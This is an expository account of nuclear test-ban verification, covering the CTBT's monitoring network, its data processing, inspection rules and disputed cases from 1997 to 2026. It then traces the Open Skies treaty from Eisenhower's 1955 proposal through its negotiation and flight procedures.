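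A signature proves only that the data have not changed since the device signed them. If someone fed a false signal into the device, it would sign that too, which is why the vaults need alarms. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) describes another safeguard, which is that most events of interest would show up at several stations, usually in different countries. A host that doctored one recording would still have to explain the others. The parties also have to trust the CTBTO, which issues and manages the keys, to match each public key to the right station.

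### From the ground to the bulletin

When a P-wave from a distant explosion reaches NOA, the seismometers turn the ground motion into a voltage, and the digitisers turn the voltage into a stream of numbers, each with an exact time. The station packs these into blocks of a few seconds and sends them to NORSAR at Kjeller, near Oslo. From there they travel over the CTBTO's private network to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, the permanent successor to the prototype in Arlington. After a link failure, the newest data are sent first, so that live monitoring resumes before the gaps are filled.

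Software at the IDC processes the recordings in ten-minute stretches. It removes faulty data and combines the seismometers' signals, as earlier arrays did. It then compares two running averages to find sudden increases in the signal. For NOA, one average covers the last 1.5 seconds and the other about a minute. If the ground has been moving by about 2 nanometres and the short average jumps to 10, the ratio is 5. When the ratio passes a set threshold, typically between 3.5 and 6 for a station without an array, the software registers a detection and records the wave's arrival time, strength and direction.

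One station's detection is not yet an event. The software looks for detections elsewhere that fit the same source, and publishes a first automatic list about an hour after the event. It also requests recordings from auxiliary stations within 30 degrees of the estimated location, or about 3,300 km, and from others that are likely to have picked up the waves. With these it produces improved lists after three and six hours, according to Coyne and colleagues. (Coxhead and Jepsen give four hours for the middle one.)

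Human analysts then correct the mistakes and add events the software missed to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The IDC aims to publish it within ten days for now, and within 48 hours once the treaty is in force. A further bulletin leaves out events that appear to be earthquakes or to have other non-nuclear causes. The member states decide whether any of the remaining events was a nuclear test.

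The treaty gives every member equal access to all the data, raw and processed. The IDC distributes about 14 terabytes a year. Some national data centres just read the bulletins, while others reanalyse the recordings from scratch. A state can also ask the IDC to apply the state's own screening rules or install the state's software in Vienna, and reasonable requests are free. If the IDC's experts help one state to identify an event, the results are available to all the others.

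NORSAR does its own analysis of events that matter to Norway, adding recordings from stations outside the IMS. Shared data can also serve another country's national monitoring. After ARCES was upgraded under a CTBTO contract between 2014 and 2016, the array's recordings went to NORSAR, the IDC and the US Air Force's monitoring centre.

### How much of the network exists

By 30 June 2025, 301 of the 321 stations were in place, and the CTBTO had certified 292 of them. It had certified only one new station since mid-2023. In the late 1990s the technical experts had thought they could install the whole network within a few years. After the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, more and more delegations argued that there was no point in finishing the network long before the treaty could enter into force. The CTBTO had a budget of $139 million for 2025. It has had about $3.1 billion since 1997,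 including $558 million for installing and upgrading stations.

The certified stations do not all deliver what the specification asks for. The figures below are the CTBTO's averages for 2024.

| Network | Planned stations | Who pays to run them, under the treaty | Data availability |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Primary seismic | 50 | CTBTO | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Host | 84.1% |
| Underwater sound | 11 | CTBTO | 84.5% |
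| Infrasound | 60 | CTBTO | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide, particles | 80 | CTBTO | 95.5% |
| Radionuclide, gases | 40 of the same 80 | CTBTO | 87.3% |

Both seismic networks fall well short of the 98% minimum, although the CTBTO calls these levels high. Auxiliary stations do only slightly worse than primary ones, so leaving the running costs to the hosts cannot be the main reason for the shortfall.

### Stations outside the list

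Countries have many good seismic stations that are not on the treaty's list. The treaty lets states use them as "cooperating national facilities". A state asks the secretariat to certify one of its stations to IMS standards and authenticate the data, and the state pays for both. The station goes on an official register if the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, agrees.

Once a national station is certified, the IDC requests its data only when a member state asks for them to help clarify a suspicious event or support a request for an on-site inspection. That state pays for the transmission. The data do not go into the daily bulletins, so a government pays to certify a station that the shared system may rarely use. No station can complete the process yet because it requires the Executive Council, which will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

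In 2013, Dahlman raised a larger problem, that a system fixed by treaty risks becoming obsolete while scientific networks keep improving. By then, scientists had set up many seismic stations as good as those in the IMS. In some areas, all the stations together could detect far more than the IMS could alone.

NOA has received a complete set of new instruments since its certification, and Ringdal and colleagues write that the IMS now detects more than its designers expected. Station locations and monitoring methods are harder to change than instruments. Moving or adding a station counts as an administrative matter, but the states directly affected have to agree. Adding a new technology, such as satellites, requires a formal amendment. Both procedures rely on bodies that will exist only once the treaty is in force.

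A case from 1998 supports Dahlman's point about detection. NORSAR was receiving data from Nilore, a Pakistani station outside the IMS, when India announced on 13 May that it had set off two nuclear explosions, of 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons. No IMS station had detected them. With Nilore's data, NORSAR could rule out any explosion at the test site above about magnitude 2.5, a limit 0.4 lower than it could have set without the station. Ringdal and colleagues conclude that India is unlikely to have set off explosions of the announced sizes.

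But when Pakistan carried out its own tests two weeks later, Nilore was not transmitting. NORSAR also lost data from the array it had helped to set up in 1992 at Apatity, in north-western Russia, when new Russian rules against sending seismic recordings to foreign organisations cut off the data in September 2020. A host could switch off an IMS station too, but once the treaty is in force, doing so would break an obligation to every other member.

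## Who judges the evidence under the test-ban treaty

The International Data Centre in Vienna can tell member states where and when the ground shook, but it has no authority to declare that the cause was a nuclear test. The treaty's protocol, as published by the CTBTO, leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states. If an event remains after the centre's screening, that means only that the screening criteria did not explain it.

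Leaving the judgment to member governments spares international civil servants from accusing one of them of breaking the treaty. It also allows the 188 signatories to reach different conclusions from the same recordings, and some of them can consult their own satellites and seismometers as well.

### Whose evidence counts

One of the hardest questions in the 1994–1996 negotiations was how much weight to give such national evidence. The United States and France, among others, wanted any government to be able to request an on-site inspection based on evidence from its national technical means. A satellite might show drilling, cables and trucks at a test site, none of which a seismometer can record. The United States did not want to hold such evidence and be unable to use it.

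China, Pakistan and several other states objected that only a few countries had these instruments, and that those countries could choose which pictures to show, accuse whomever they liked, and use the resulting inspection to look around a military site. Some delegations also feared that "national technical means" would become a euphemism for espionage. China wanted only data from the shared network to count. It proposed adding satellites and detectors for an explosion's electromagnetic pulse to that network, so that every member would have them.

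Under the compromise, an inspection request may rest on data from the IMS, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. A state must have obtained its own information in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. The word "technical" appears to rule out an informer's report. Much as under the ABM Treaty, members may not interfere with one another's national technical means, but they may shield sensitive sites unrelated to testing. The treaty includes the two extra technologies China wanted only as possibilities for later study.

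The negotiators also had to decide how many votes an inspection would need. The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the Executive Council voted to stop them, while China wanted a two-thirds majority in favour, or 34 of the 51 members. A draft of June 1996 required a simple majority of 26, but in August the United States and China settled on 30.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
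| 6 hours after the request | The CTBTO's director-general passes it to the accused state |
| 72 hours after the director-general asks for an explanation | The accused state must reply |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes, and an inspection needs 30 votes |
| 6 days after the request | Inspectors arrive in the country |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors report on progress and continue unless a majority votes to stop them |
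| 60 days | The inspection ends unless a majority extends it, by up to 70 days |

No state has the veto that the Soviet Union demanded in 1958. But abstentions count against a request for an inspection, so 22 members can block it without voting no. If the council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections.

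The inspectors report facts, and the council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty. The conference of all members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations. The treaty therefore provides for collective judgement, but only by governments.

### A tremor in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its test site. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site, and US officials suspected a secret nuclear test. The US government asked Russia for an explanation, and newspapers reported the story before the end of the month.

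The seismic data did not support the suspicion. The prototype data centre in Arlington was already running, and seismologists outside government could use recordings from several countries. They placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the test site, and identified a smaller one that followed in the same area about four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. In November, after consulting a panel of outside experts, the CIA announced that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had no connection with the activity at the test site. The panel could not say for certain whether the event was an earthquake.

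The activity at the test site and the tremor were both real, but it was a mistake to connect them. Shared recordings helped to correct the mistake, but that took about eleven weeks, and the treaty would have required the Executive Council to vote on an inspection within four days. A member that trusted American intelligence might well have voted in favor, and Russia would have complained of the abuse that China and Pakistan had predicted.

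### Easy cases in North Korea

North Korea has not signed the treaty, and it announced each of its six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Ninety-four IMS seismic stations recorded the test of 12 February 2013. The CTBTO described the event only as explosion-like based on these recordings. About 55 days later, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected radioactive xenon isotopes in a ratio consistent with a nuclear explosion on that date.

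Governments still disagreed about the yield, but they did not need to agree on it to know that North Korea had tested a bomb. South Korea's defence ministry estimated less than 10 kilotons, while Germany's geological institute at first estimated 40.

Small tremors near the test site were harder to interpret. On 23 September 2017, three weeks after the sixth test, China's earthquake agency reported a "suspected explosion" of magnitude 3.4. A South Korean official thought the tremor was natural, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'*. CTBTO head Lassina Zerbo wrote on Twitter that the tremors were unlikely to be man-made and resembled a collapse that had followed the test. The Chinese agency later agreed that the cause was natural. Zerbo had no authority to settle the question, but he published his opinion within hours, and governments could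 check it against the recordings.

### The stations that went quiet

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. IMS stations recorded seismic waves and infrasound. Over the following days, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped sending data to Vienna.

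The operators blamed communication problems. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said sending such data was voluntary. Some of the stations came back online later that month and began sending their stored recordings. In October the United States announced that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion, which happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile.

An accident of that kind would not have broken the test ban, and nobody has shown that Russia switched the stations off to hide it. But the gap appeared just when other countries wanted the data, and a digital signature cannot prevent a host country from withholding data.

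### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. His speech is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He also said that China had used decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in an underground cavity to muffle the explosion, and had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he did not say that the 2020 test was that large.

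China called the charge groundless and an excuse for the United States to resume testing. China had some reason for suspicion, since DiNanno brought up the event more than five years after it happened, while explaining President Trump's order to test "on an equal basis" with Russia and China.

The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said at a think tank in Washington that station PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude of 2.75 at 09:18 UTC, and that there was "very little possibility" of anything but a single explosion (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw*, 2026).

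PS23 belongs to the IMS, so the US government was basing its public case on shared data. The CTBTO (2026) was more careful in its statement that day, saying that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart and that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. The published coordinates are about 60 km apart, although locations for such weak signals are uncertain. The network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that.

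Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that Norway's NORSAR also found the signal but could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. NORSAR concluded that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they can be in an explosion, but that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. Satellite pictures did not help either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

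Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, re-examined the recordings using waveform cross-correlation, which searches for signals shaped like those of earlier events from the same area. Kitov sets out three possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that the data centre missed, or no test.

### How big could it have been?

The published relation for the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan gives a rough idea of the yield, if the rock at China's Lop Nur site behaves in a similar way. With *M* for magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons,

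*M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A magnitude of 2.75 gives log *Y* = −2.27, or about 5 tons. Yeaw's figure was 10 tons of nuclear yield, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. The two figures are reasonably close, given that scientists fitted the formula to far larger explosions.

If the explosion took place in a cavity, its yield could have been much larger, because a cavity muffles the seismic signal. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that this effect, called decoupling, reduces the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock and gave 70 as the highest factor recorded in salt. If the yield without a cavity is 10 tons, a muffled bomb in rock could have been 200 to 400 tons. Yeaw himself said that the yield was "impossible to tell" from the magnitude. The same recording therefore fits a militarily useful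 test, a tiny experiment and possibly a small earthquake.

Shared data showed that no large explosion took place at Lop Nur that day and that there was a real signal at the time Washington gave. Other countries could also see that the public seismic evidence was weaker than Yeaw made it sound. The United States may have better evidence that it has not released. When a Japanese reporter asked whether the case rested on circumstantial evidence or intelligence, Yeaw would not add to what he had already said.

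Inspectors might have found more evidence if they had arrived in the summer of 2020. Argon-37, one of the gases they would look for, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so almost none from a test that June would be left by 2026.

### Is the treaty unverifiable?

The United States has since widened its criticism from China to the treaty. In October 2026 its mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

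The charge has some basis. An advisory group to the CTBTO (2019) stressed that all signatories read the treaty as a ban on explosions of any yield. The five main nuclear powers interpret the ban as covering any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Such a reaction can release too little energy for a distant seismometer to record. The CTBTO weakened its own position in both of its February statements by saying that its network is meant to ensure no nuclear explosion goes undetected, while also giving a detection threshold of 500 tons.

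But the network was never meant to verify the treaty alone. At known test sites, comparison with earlier explosions may allow detection of tests as small as a few tons, according to a 2020 report from an American weapons laboratory that Liang cites. The treaty also provides for inspections, which the United States has blocked by not ratifying it. Very small tests also have limited value. The National Academies thought tests under 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, but that improving implosion designs would require tests of 100 tons to a kiloton. To hide tests of that size, a government would have to rely on an underground cavity to muffle the explosion as planned. "Unverifiable" is a fair description for the smallest tests, but not for the system as a whole, which detected every North Korean test.

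### Running without a treaty in force

The Geneva talks ended on 9 August 1996 without consensus, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty a month later, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. India had blocked agreement, partly because the treaty could enter into force only if 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, ratified it. Nine of these ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

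Until the treaty enters into force, the Preparatory Commission collects the recordings and publishes the bulletins, but there is no Executive Council, members have no duty to answer one another's questions within 48 hours, and no inspections can be held under the treaty. The United States could therefore accuse China in 2026 without having to submit its evidence to anyone, and China had no obligation to admit inspectors if it denied the charge.

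Russia's withdrawal of its ratification had a limited effect on the CTBTO's work. The treaty was already blocked from entering into force, and Moscow said it would remain a signatory and keep its monitoring stations running. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in November 2026 that Russian experts were taking part in the CTBTO's latest inspection exercise. Still, the 2019 episode showed how Moscow understands its duty to send data while the treaty is not in force.

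American policy is less clear. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its own ability to detect low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The experiment will help other countries only if Washington shares the recordings. In May the United States had joined France and Britain in proposing talks among the five main nuclear powers on monitoring tests of any yield. US officials told the Wall Street Journal in September that they had also been talking privately with China about the 2020 event. CNN then reported that the two countries had discussed visiting each other's test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that they had proposed such visits.

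Site visits could begin before the treaty enters into force. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues for voluntary measures at the test sites in the meantime. These measures might address doubts about very small explosions better than any number of new seismic stations, but the other signatories would see only what the participants agreed to release.

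The CTBTO still rehearses the inspections it cannot yet carry out. In November 2026 it brought about 250 experts from more than 60 countries to Namibia. One team played the inspectors and another played the suspected state. The organisers had planted evidence of a nuclear test for the inspectors to find.

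## Open Skies from Eisenhower's 1955 offer to the 1992 treaty

An aircraft usually has to cross a country's border to photograph a missile base, whereas a seismometer can record a nuclear test from another continent. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft cross their borders to take such photographs, but the Soviet leaders refused. In March 1992 the United States, Russia and 23 other countries signed a treaty allowing these flights, more than thirty years after satellites had begun taking similar pictures.

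### The offer at Geneva

On 21 July 1955, at a summit of American, Soviet, British and French leaders, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" (*Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, 1955). Each would then let the other's photographers into its territory to take as many pictures as they liked and carry them home. The plan did not cover either country's bases abroad. Eisenhower presented it as a safeguard against surprise attack and the beginning of a wider inspection system.

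Several advisers contributed to the proposal. The economist Walt Rostow traced the idea to a meeting at the Quantico Marine base that Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, had organised shortly before the summit. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *President Eisenhower and Harold Stassen* gives Stassen, another special assistant, most of the credit for the drafting.

The UNIDIR study *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004) remarks on an apparent lack of preparation. The American delegation had worked to give that impression. The day before the speech, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles drafted a top-secret cable (*Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, 1955) saying that his department, the Pentagon and Stassen had considered the idea "for some little time". He added that nobody in Washington should let on that the move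 was "premeditated and prearranged".

### What Moscow stood to lose

On the morning of 20 July, Eisenhower told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that he would agree to mutual overflights and that the United States would lose nothing by them. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast, President's Villa, Geneva* (1955), he said the Soviets already knew where the American installations were. An official report on the atomic bomb project had included a plan of the Hanford plutonium works, which he called "a perfect bomber's map". The United States knew far less about Soviet sites. Dulles cabled that American military advisers agreed the United States would gain more information than the Soviet Union.

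Aerial photographs that could reveal preparations for a surprise attack could also help plan one. Dunay and colleagues quote a 1985 assessment that the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate and complete target data. They doubt that any American politician was planning such an attack, but Soviet leaders could not be sure.

Khrushchev turned the idea down at the buffet after the session. Bohlen's (1955) *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* records him as saying that the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information each side's intelligence services already had, and would leave the weapons in place. Two weeks later Premier Nikolai Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet that both countries were so large that they could hide anything, and that the plan ignored forces stationed in other countries, where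 the United States was building up a network of bases.

In November 1956 Moscow offered a limited version of Open Skies, with aerial photography allowed up to 500 miles on either side of the line between East and West in Europe, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks*. That would have covered the main NATO and Warsaw Pact forces but excluded most of the Soviet Union.

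### Sincere offer or propaganda?

Dulles certainly had publicity in mind. He predicted in a cable that the proposal's "spectacular appearance" might deprive the Soviet Union of the propaganda advantage of its slogan "ban the bomb". After the summit, a paper in the State Department records urged American diplomats to "worry" the plan "like a dog with a bone" at the United Nations.

*U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* argues that the offer was never a serious attempt at arms control. It was one-sided, and American officials assumed Moscow would probably refuse. The plan might not even have prevented a surprise attack. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, said he could launch one against the Soviet Union no matter how many observation flights took place.

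Some of the evidence that the offer was sincere comes from a closed meeting a week after the speech, described in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Dulles argued against treating the plan "as if it were a propaganda stunt". He wanted to send Moscow a detailed note, which Stassen's staff were already drafting, and to wait at least a month before criticising the Soviets for not accepting. Eisenhower said he had told Khrushchev that he would accept the Soviet plan for ground inspectors if Khrushchev accepted the flights.

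Officials who wanted only publicity would have had little reason to talk this way in secret. But Washington stood to gain photographs if Moscow accepted and a propaganda victory if it refused. The offer was probably both sincere and a propaganda move. Eisenhower seems to have been ready to carry it out, and Dulles valued the embarrassment it would cause Moscow.

Eisenhower had another way to get the pictures. Before the summit, he had approved development of the U-2, an aircraft designed to fly at very high altitude. *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block 1999), a US Defense Department history, counts 24 U-2 missions over the Soviet Union, the first in July 1956. The missions ended in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The first CORONA satellite photographs came back that August, and satellites eventually showed both superpowers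 more than the flights Eisenhower had proposed would have.

### Why Bush revived the idea

Aerial inspection next made progress at a conference in Stockholm from 1984 to 1986, where European and North American governments negotiated rules for observing military exercises. Soviet negotiators called such inspection "a legalized means of collecting intelligence data" until 20 days before the end, when the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, announced that Moscow would accept it. NATO wanted inspectors to bring their own aircraft, while the Soviet Union insisted on the inspected country's plane and crew because a foreign plane might carry hidden equipment. The final document left the choice of aircraft to mutual agreement, with no provision for what would happen if the parties failed to agree.

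President George H. W. Bush proposed Open Skies again on 12 May 1989, in a speech at Texas A&M University. He said that Soviet willingness to accept it would "reveal their commitment to change". Clear and Block add that Gorbachev's arms-control proposals had been overshadowing those of the Bush administration, which wanted to regain the initiative. As in 1955, the US government valued the offer's political effect at least as much as the photographs.

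Aircraft could fly below clouds, and their routes were harder to predict than a satellite's orbit. These were modest improvements over satellites for the superpowers, but smaller states had more to gain. Thomson's Los Alamos National Laboratory briefing, *The Treaty on Open Skies*, notes that many European countries worried about their neighbours' forces but could not afford detailed satellite observation, and that some were in regions where old political and ethnic disputes could return after the Cold War.

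Bush's staff had first planned a bilateral arrangement, which would have left the allies on both sides dependent on what the superpowers chose to tell them. Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, persuaded Bush to include them. Mulroney's foreign minister, Joe Clark, pointed out that smaller states had accepted satellite surveillance only because they could not stop it. Under Open Skies, rules would govern flights over their territory, and they could observe other countries in return, including, for Warsaw Pact members, the Soviet Union.

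Some of these countries acted before the treaty was concluded. In January 1990 a Canadian military aircraft made a trial flight over Hungary. In May 1991, while the wider talks were in recess, Hungary and Romania signed a bilateral Open Skies agreement, which Dunay and colleagues call the first practical breakthrough for Open Skies. It let two neighbours without reconnaissance satellites observe each other, whatever the United States and the Soviet Union decided.

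### Ottawa and Budapest

NATO's 16 members and the Warsaw Pact's seven opened talks in Ottawa on 12 February 1990. German unification took up much of the ministers' attention, and after two weeks the negotiators had settled only simple matters such as where to deposit the treaty. They met again in Budapest from 23 April to 10 May. Foreign ministers had reserved the next two days for a signing ceremony, but the negotiators had not agreed on a treaty.

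Thomson and Dunay and colleagues describe the positions from which the two sides started:

| Question | Soviet Union | NATO | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aircraft? | The observed country may insist on its own | The observing country's | The observing country's, unless the observed country supplies one |
| Which sensors? | Cameras and a coarse radar | Each country's best | Commercially available types, with agreed limits |
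| Who receives the images? | Every member | NATO members, for flights by NATO members | Any member that pays for a copy |
| How much territory? | Members' territory except security areas, plus their bases in other countries | All the members' territory | All the members' territory, except near borders with non-members |

The Soviet military still feared hidden sensors, so Moscow wanted the right to supply the aircraft itself, which negotiators called the "taxi option". Because a host could offer a plane with poor cameras, the treaty requires the host's plane to carry every permitted type of sensor, working at the agreed resolution. Accounts differ on when Washington stopped opposing the taxi option. Dunay and colleagues describe a compromise between foreign ministers James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze in 1990, whereas Clear and Block date full American acceptance to January 1992.

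The Soviet Union also worried that Western technology would make the flights an unequal exchange. Both sides agreed to ban equipment that could monitor communications. At Budapest, according to Clear and Block, the Soviet Union and its allies wanted cameras to show details no smaller than 30 cm, while NATO insisted on 15 cm. The treaty set the limit at 30 cm. At that resolution an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but would find it much harder to tell one Russian tank from another. Moscow accepted infrared sensors and a sharper radar than it had wanted.

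Image sharing is the rule that most clearly separates Open Skies from national satellite photography. The Soviet Union proposed it despite a long record of secrecy, demanding "equality in acquiring and in access to information", partly to offset the West's technical lead. The American delegate, John Hawes, objected that countries would improve their camouflage once they saw what the cameras could detect. His concern was reasonable, but sharing also let countries too poor to run an aircraft obtain the images.

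The West got most of what it wanted on territory. Soviet negotiators had asked to close areas for national security and to keep aircraft at least 10,000 metres above nuclear plants, chemical plants and cities. They also wanted flights over American bases in countries such as the Philippines, which Eisenhower's plan had left out. They gave up all of this except some special rules for hazardous sites. The treaty allows routes to be restricted only for flight safety, apart from a 10 km strip along borders with non-members. In return, the Soviet Union gained the right to fly over all of the United States and Canada. Later trial flights passed over the White House and Russian missile silos. One over Frankfurt airport stopped all other traffic for about an hour and a half.

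### From two alliances to 25 states

The talks stopped after Budapest while governments concentrated on German unification and a treaty to limit conventional forces in Europe. NATO tried to include aerial inspection in that treaty, but gave up because the two sides disagreed too much to settle the details in time.

Before the conventional forces treaty was signed in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces out of the area it covered. Many went east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty's inspectors could not go. The United States could watch them by satellite, but most of the other parties could not. An Open Skies treaty that covered Siberia would let those countries check for themselves.

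NATO then revised its position and agreed to share images with every member, limit sensors to types that all could buy, and let the observed country provide the aircraft. In exchange it asked Moscow to accept militarily useful sensors, open all its airspace, and pay the costs whenever it supplied the plane. A Canadian official took the offer to Moscow in April 1991. That summer the German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, also urged the Soviet government to resume the talks. He wrote on behalf of the Western European Union, which Moscow found easier to deal with than NATO.

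Dunay and colleagues argue that the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 "changed everything". Thomson's chronology suggests it mattered less, because Moscow had agreed to another session just before the coup. But Soviet diplomats received instructions that let them accept NATO's main terms only after the coup. Formal talks resumed in Vienna that November.

By then the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, and the Soviet Union broke up in December. Russia took over the Soviet seat, and Belarus and Ukraine joined the talks in January 1992. The original plan for flights between two alliances made little sense once one had dissolved. Under the treaty, each state has its own right to observe any other, although states may form groups.

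Almost every country wanted to fly over Russia or Ukraine, so the negotiators had to ration the flights. Russia and Belarus, which formed a group, would together accept up to 42 flights a year, as would the United States. Germany would accept 12 and Portugal two. In 1989 the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies had estimated that the United States could tolerate about one Warsaw Pact flight a week, so the American quota was within that limit.

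Twenty-five countries signed the Open Skies treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Bush had revived the idea to test Gorbachev's openness, but by the signing Gorbachev was out of office and the Soviet Union had dissolved. The smaller states still had their reasons to want the flights. The signatories had not yet settled how to check that a camera showed no more detail than the treaty allowed, or who would pay when the observed country supplied the plane. They made nearly 400 test flights before the treaty entered into force in January 2002.

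## How Open Skies certified its sensors, shared its images and lost two major parties

Russia made the first official Open Skies flight in August 2002. The parties owned the aircraft and cameras, but they inspected one another's equipment before it flew, and every party could obtain copies of the pictures. They made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

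### One flight, step by step

Suppose Norway wanted to photograph military bases in northern Russia in 2003. The full treaty text, available in NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*, sets out the procedure almost hour by hour.

Norway first needs to be allocated a flight. The treaty obliges it to accept up to seven flights a year over its territory, or five during the first few years, and it may not make more flights than it accepts. Its first allocation was two flights over Russia and Belarus and one over Poland. The parties negotiate the allocations every autumn, according to the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts their meetings in Vienna.

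Norway gives Russia at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and informs all other parties at the same time. Russia has 24 hours to reply and say whether Norway may bring its own aircraft or must use a Russian one. Russia had fought during the negotiations for the right to insist on its own aircraft, but it soon relaxed its position. In July 2002, Dunay and colleagues report, Russia said it would not normally supply aircraft for flights from Ulan-Ude in Siberia, partly for financial reasons. A host that insists on its own plane must pay its operating costs.

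If Russia agrees, the Norwegians arrive in a C-130 transport plane with a pod of cameras Norway shares with nine other countries. Covers block the cameras during the journey and can be removed only from outside the plane. Up to ten Russian inspectors then have eight hours to search the aircraft for anything the parties have not approved, using X-ray and ultrasonic equipment and a video probe. If they find anything unapproved, Russia can forbid the flight. The inspectors can also ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a test target near the airfield. If Russia had supplied the plane, Norwegian inspectors would have checked its sensors instead.

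The Norwegians hand over their route at least 24 hours before take-off. It can cover up to 5,000 km if they start from Kubinka, near Moscow, or 6,500 km from Vorkuta in the Arctic. The aircraft may not circle over a target. The Russians have four hours to accept the route or propose changes. They can propose changes only because of the weather, a problem at an airfield or a breach of the treaty's planning rules. If the two sides still disagree eight hours after the Norwegians submitted the route, the Norwegians can go home without using up one of their flights. Otherwise they have 96 hours from their arrival to complete the mission, and air traffic controllers must give them priority over ordinary traffic.

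Two Russian monitors and an interpreter fly with them, and a larger aircraft carries one more monitor for each sensor control station. The monitors can walk around the plane, enter the cockpit, listen to the radio and watch the operators work the cameras.

The crew may not transmit any images during the flight, so nobody can use them to aim an immediate attack. After landing, both sides watch the film being sealed in a container. A laboratory in Russia can develop it within three days, or one in Norway can develop it within ten days of the plane's departure. Two officials from the other country may watch every step. Norway keeps the original negative and Russia gets a copy made directly from it.

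Within a week of leaving Russia, Norway sends all the parties a report listing the route, the sensors used and the amount of data collected. Other parties, such as Portugal or Hungary, can then order copies of any part of the film and pay for the duplication.

The schedule's obvious weakness is that the Russians know the route a full day before take-off, which is long enough to drive a missile launcher into a shed. Dunay and colleagues acknowledge this but think some surprise remains. A single flight is good for photographing barracks, airfields and missile silos, which nobody can move in a day, but a vehicle's absence from the photographs proves little.

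### Four sensors and their limits

The treaty permits four types of sensor, and every party must be able to buy the equipment commercially.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Main use |
|---|---:|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm | Photographs in daylight and clear weather |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | Live view of the ground during the flight |
| Infrared scanners | 50 cm | Heat images by day or night |
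| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | Images through cloud and darkness |

Infrared scanners could show which vehicles had recently run their engines, or how full a fuel tank was. For the first few years, using them required the consent of both countries. Radar with a resolution of three metres could show buildings, ships and airports but could not reliably show a tank. Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, writes that by the end of 2021 the parties were using only still and video cameras.

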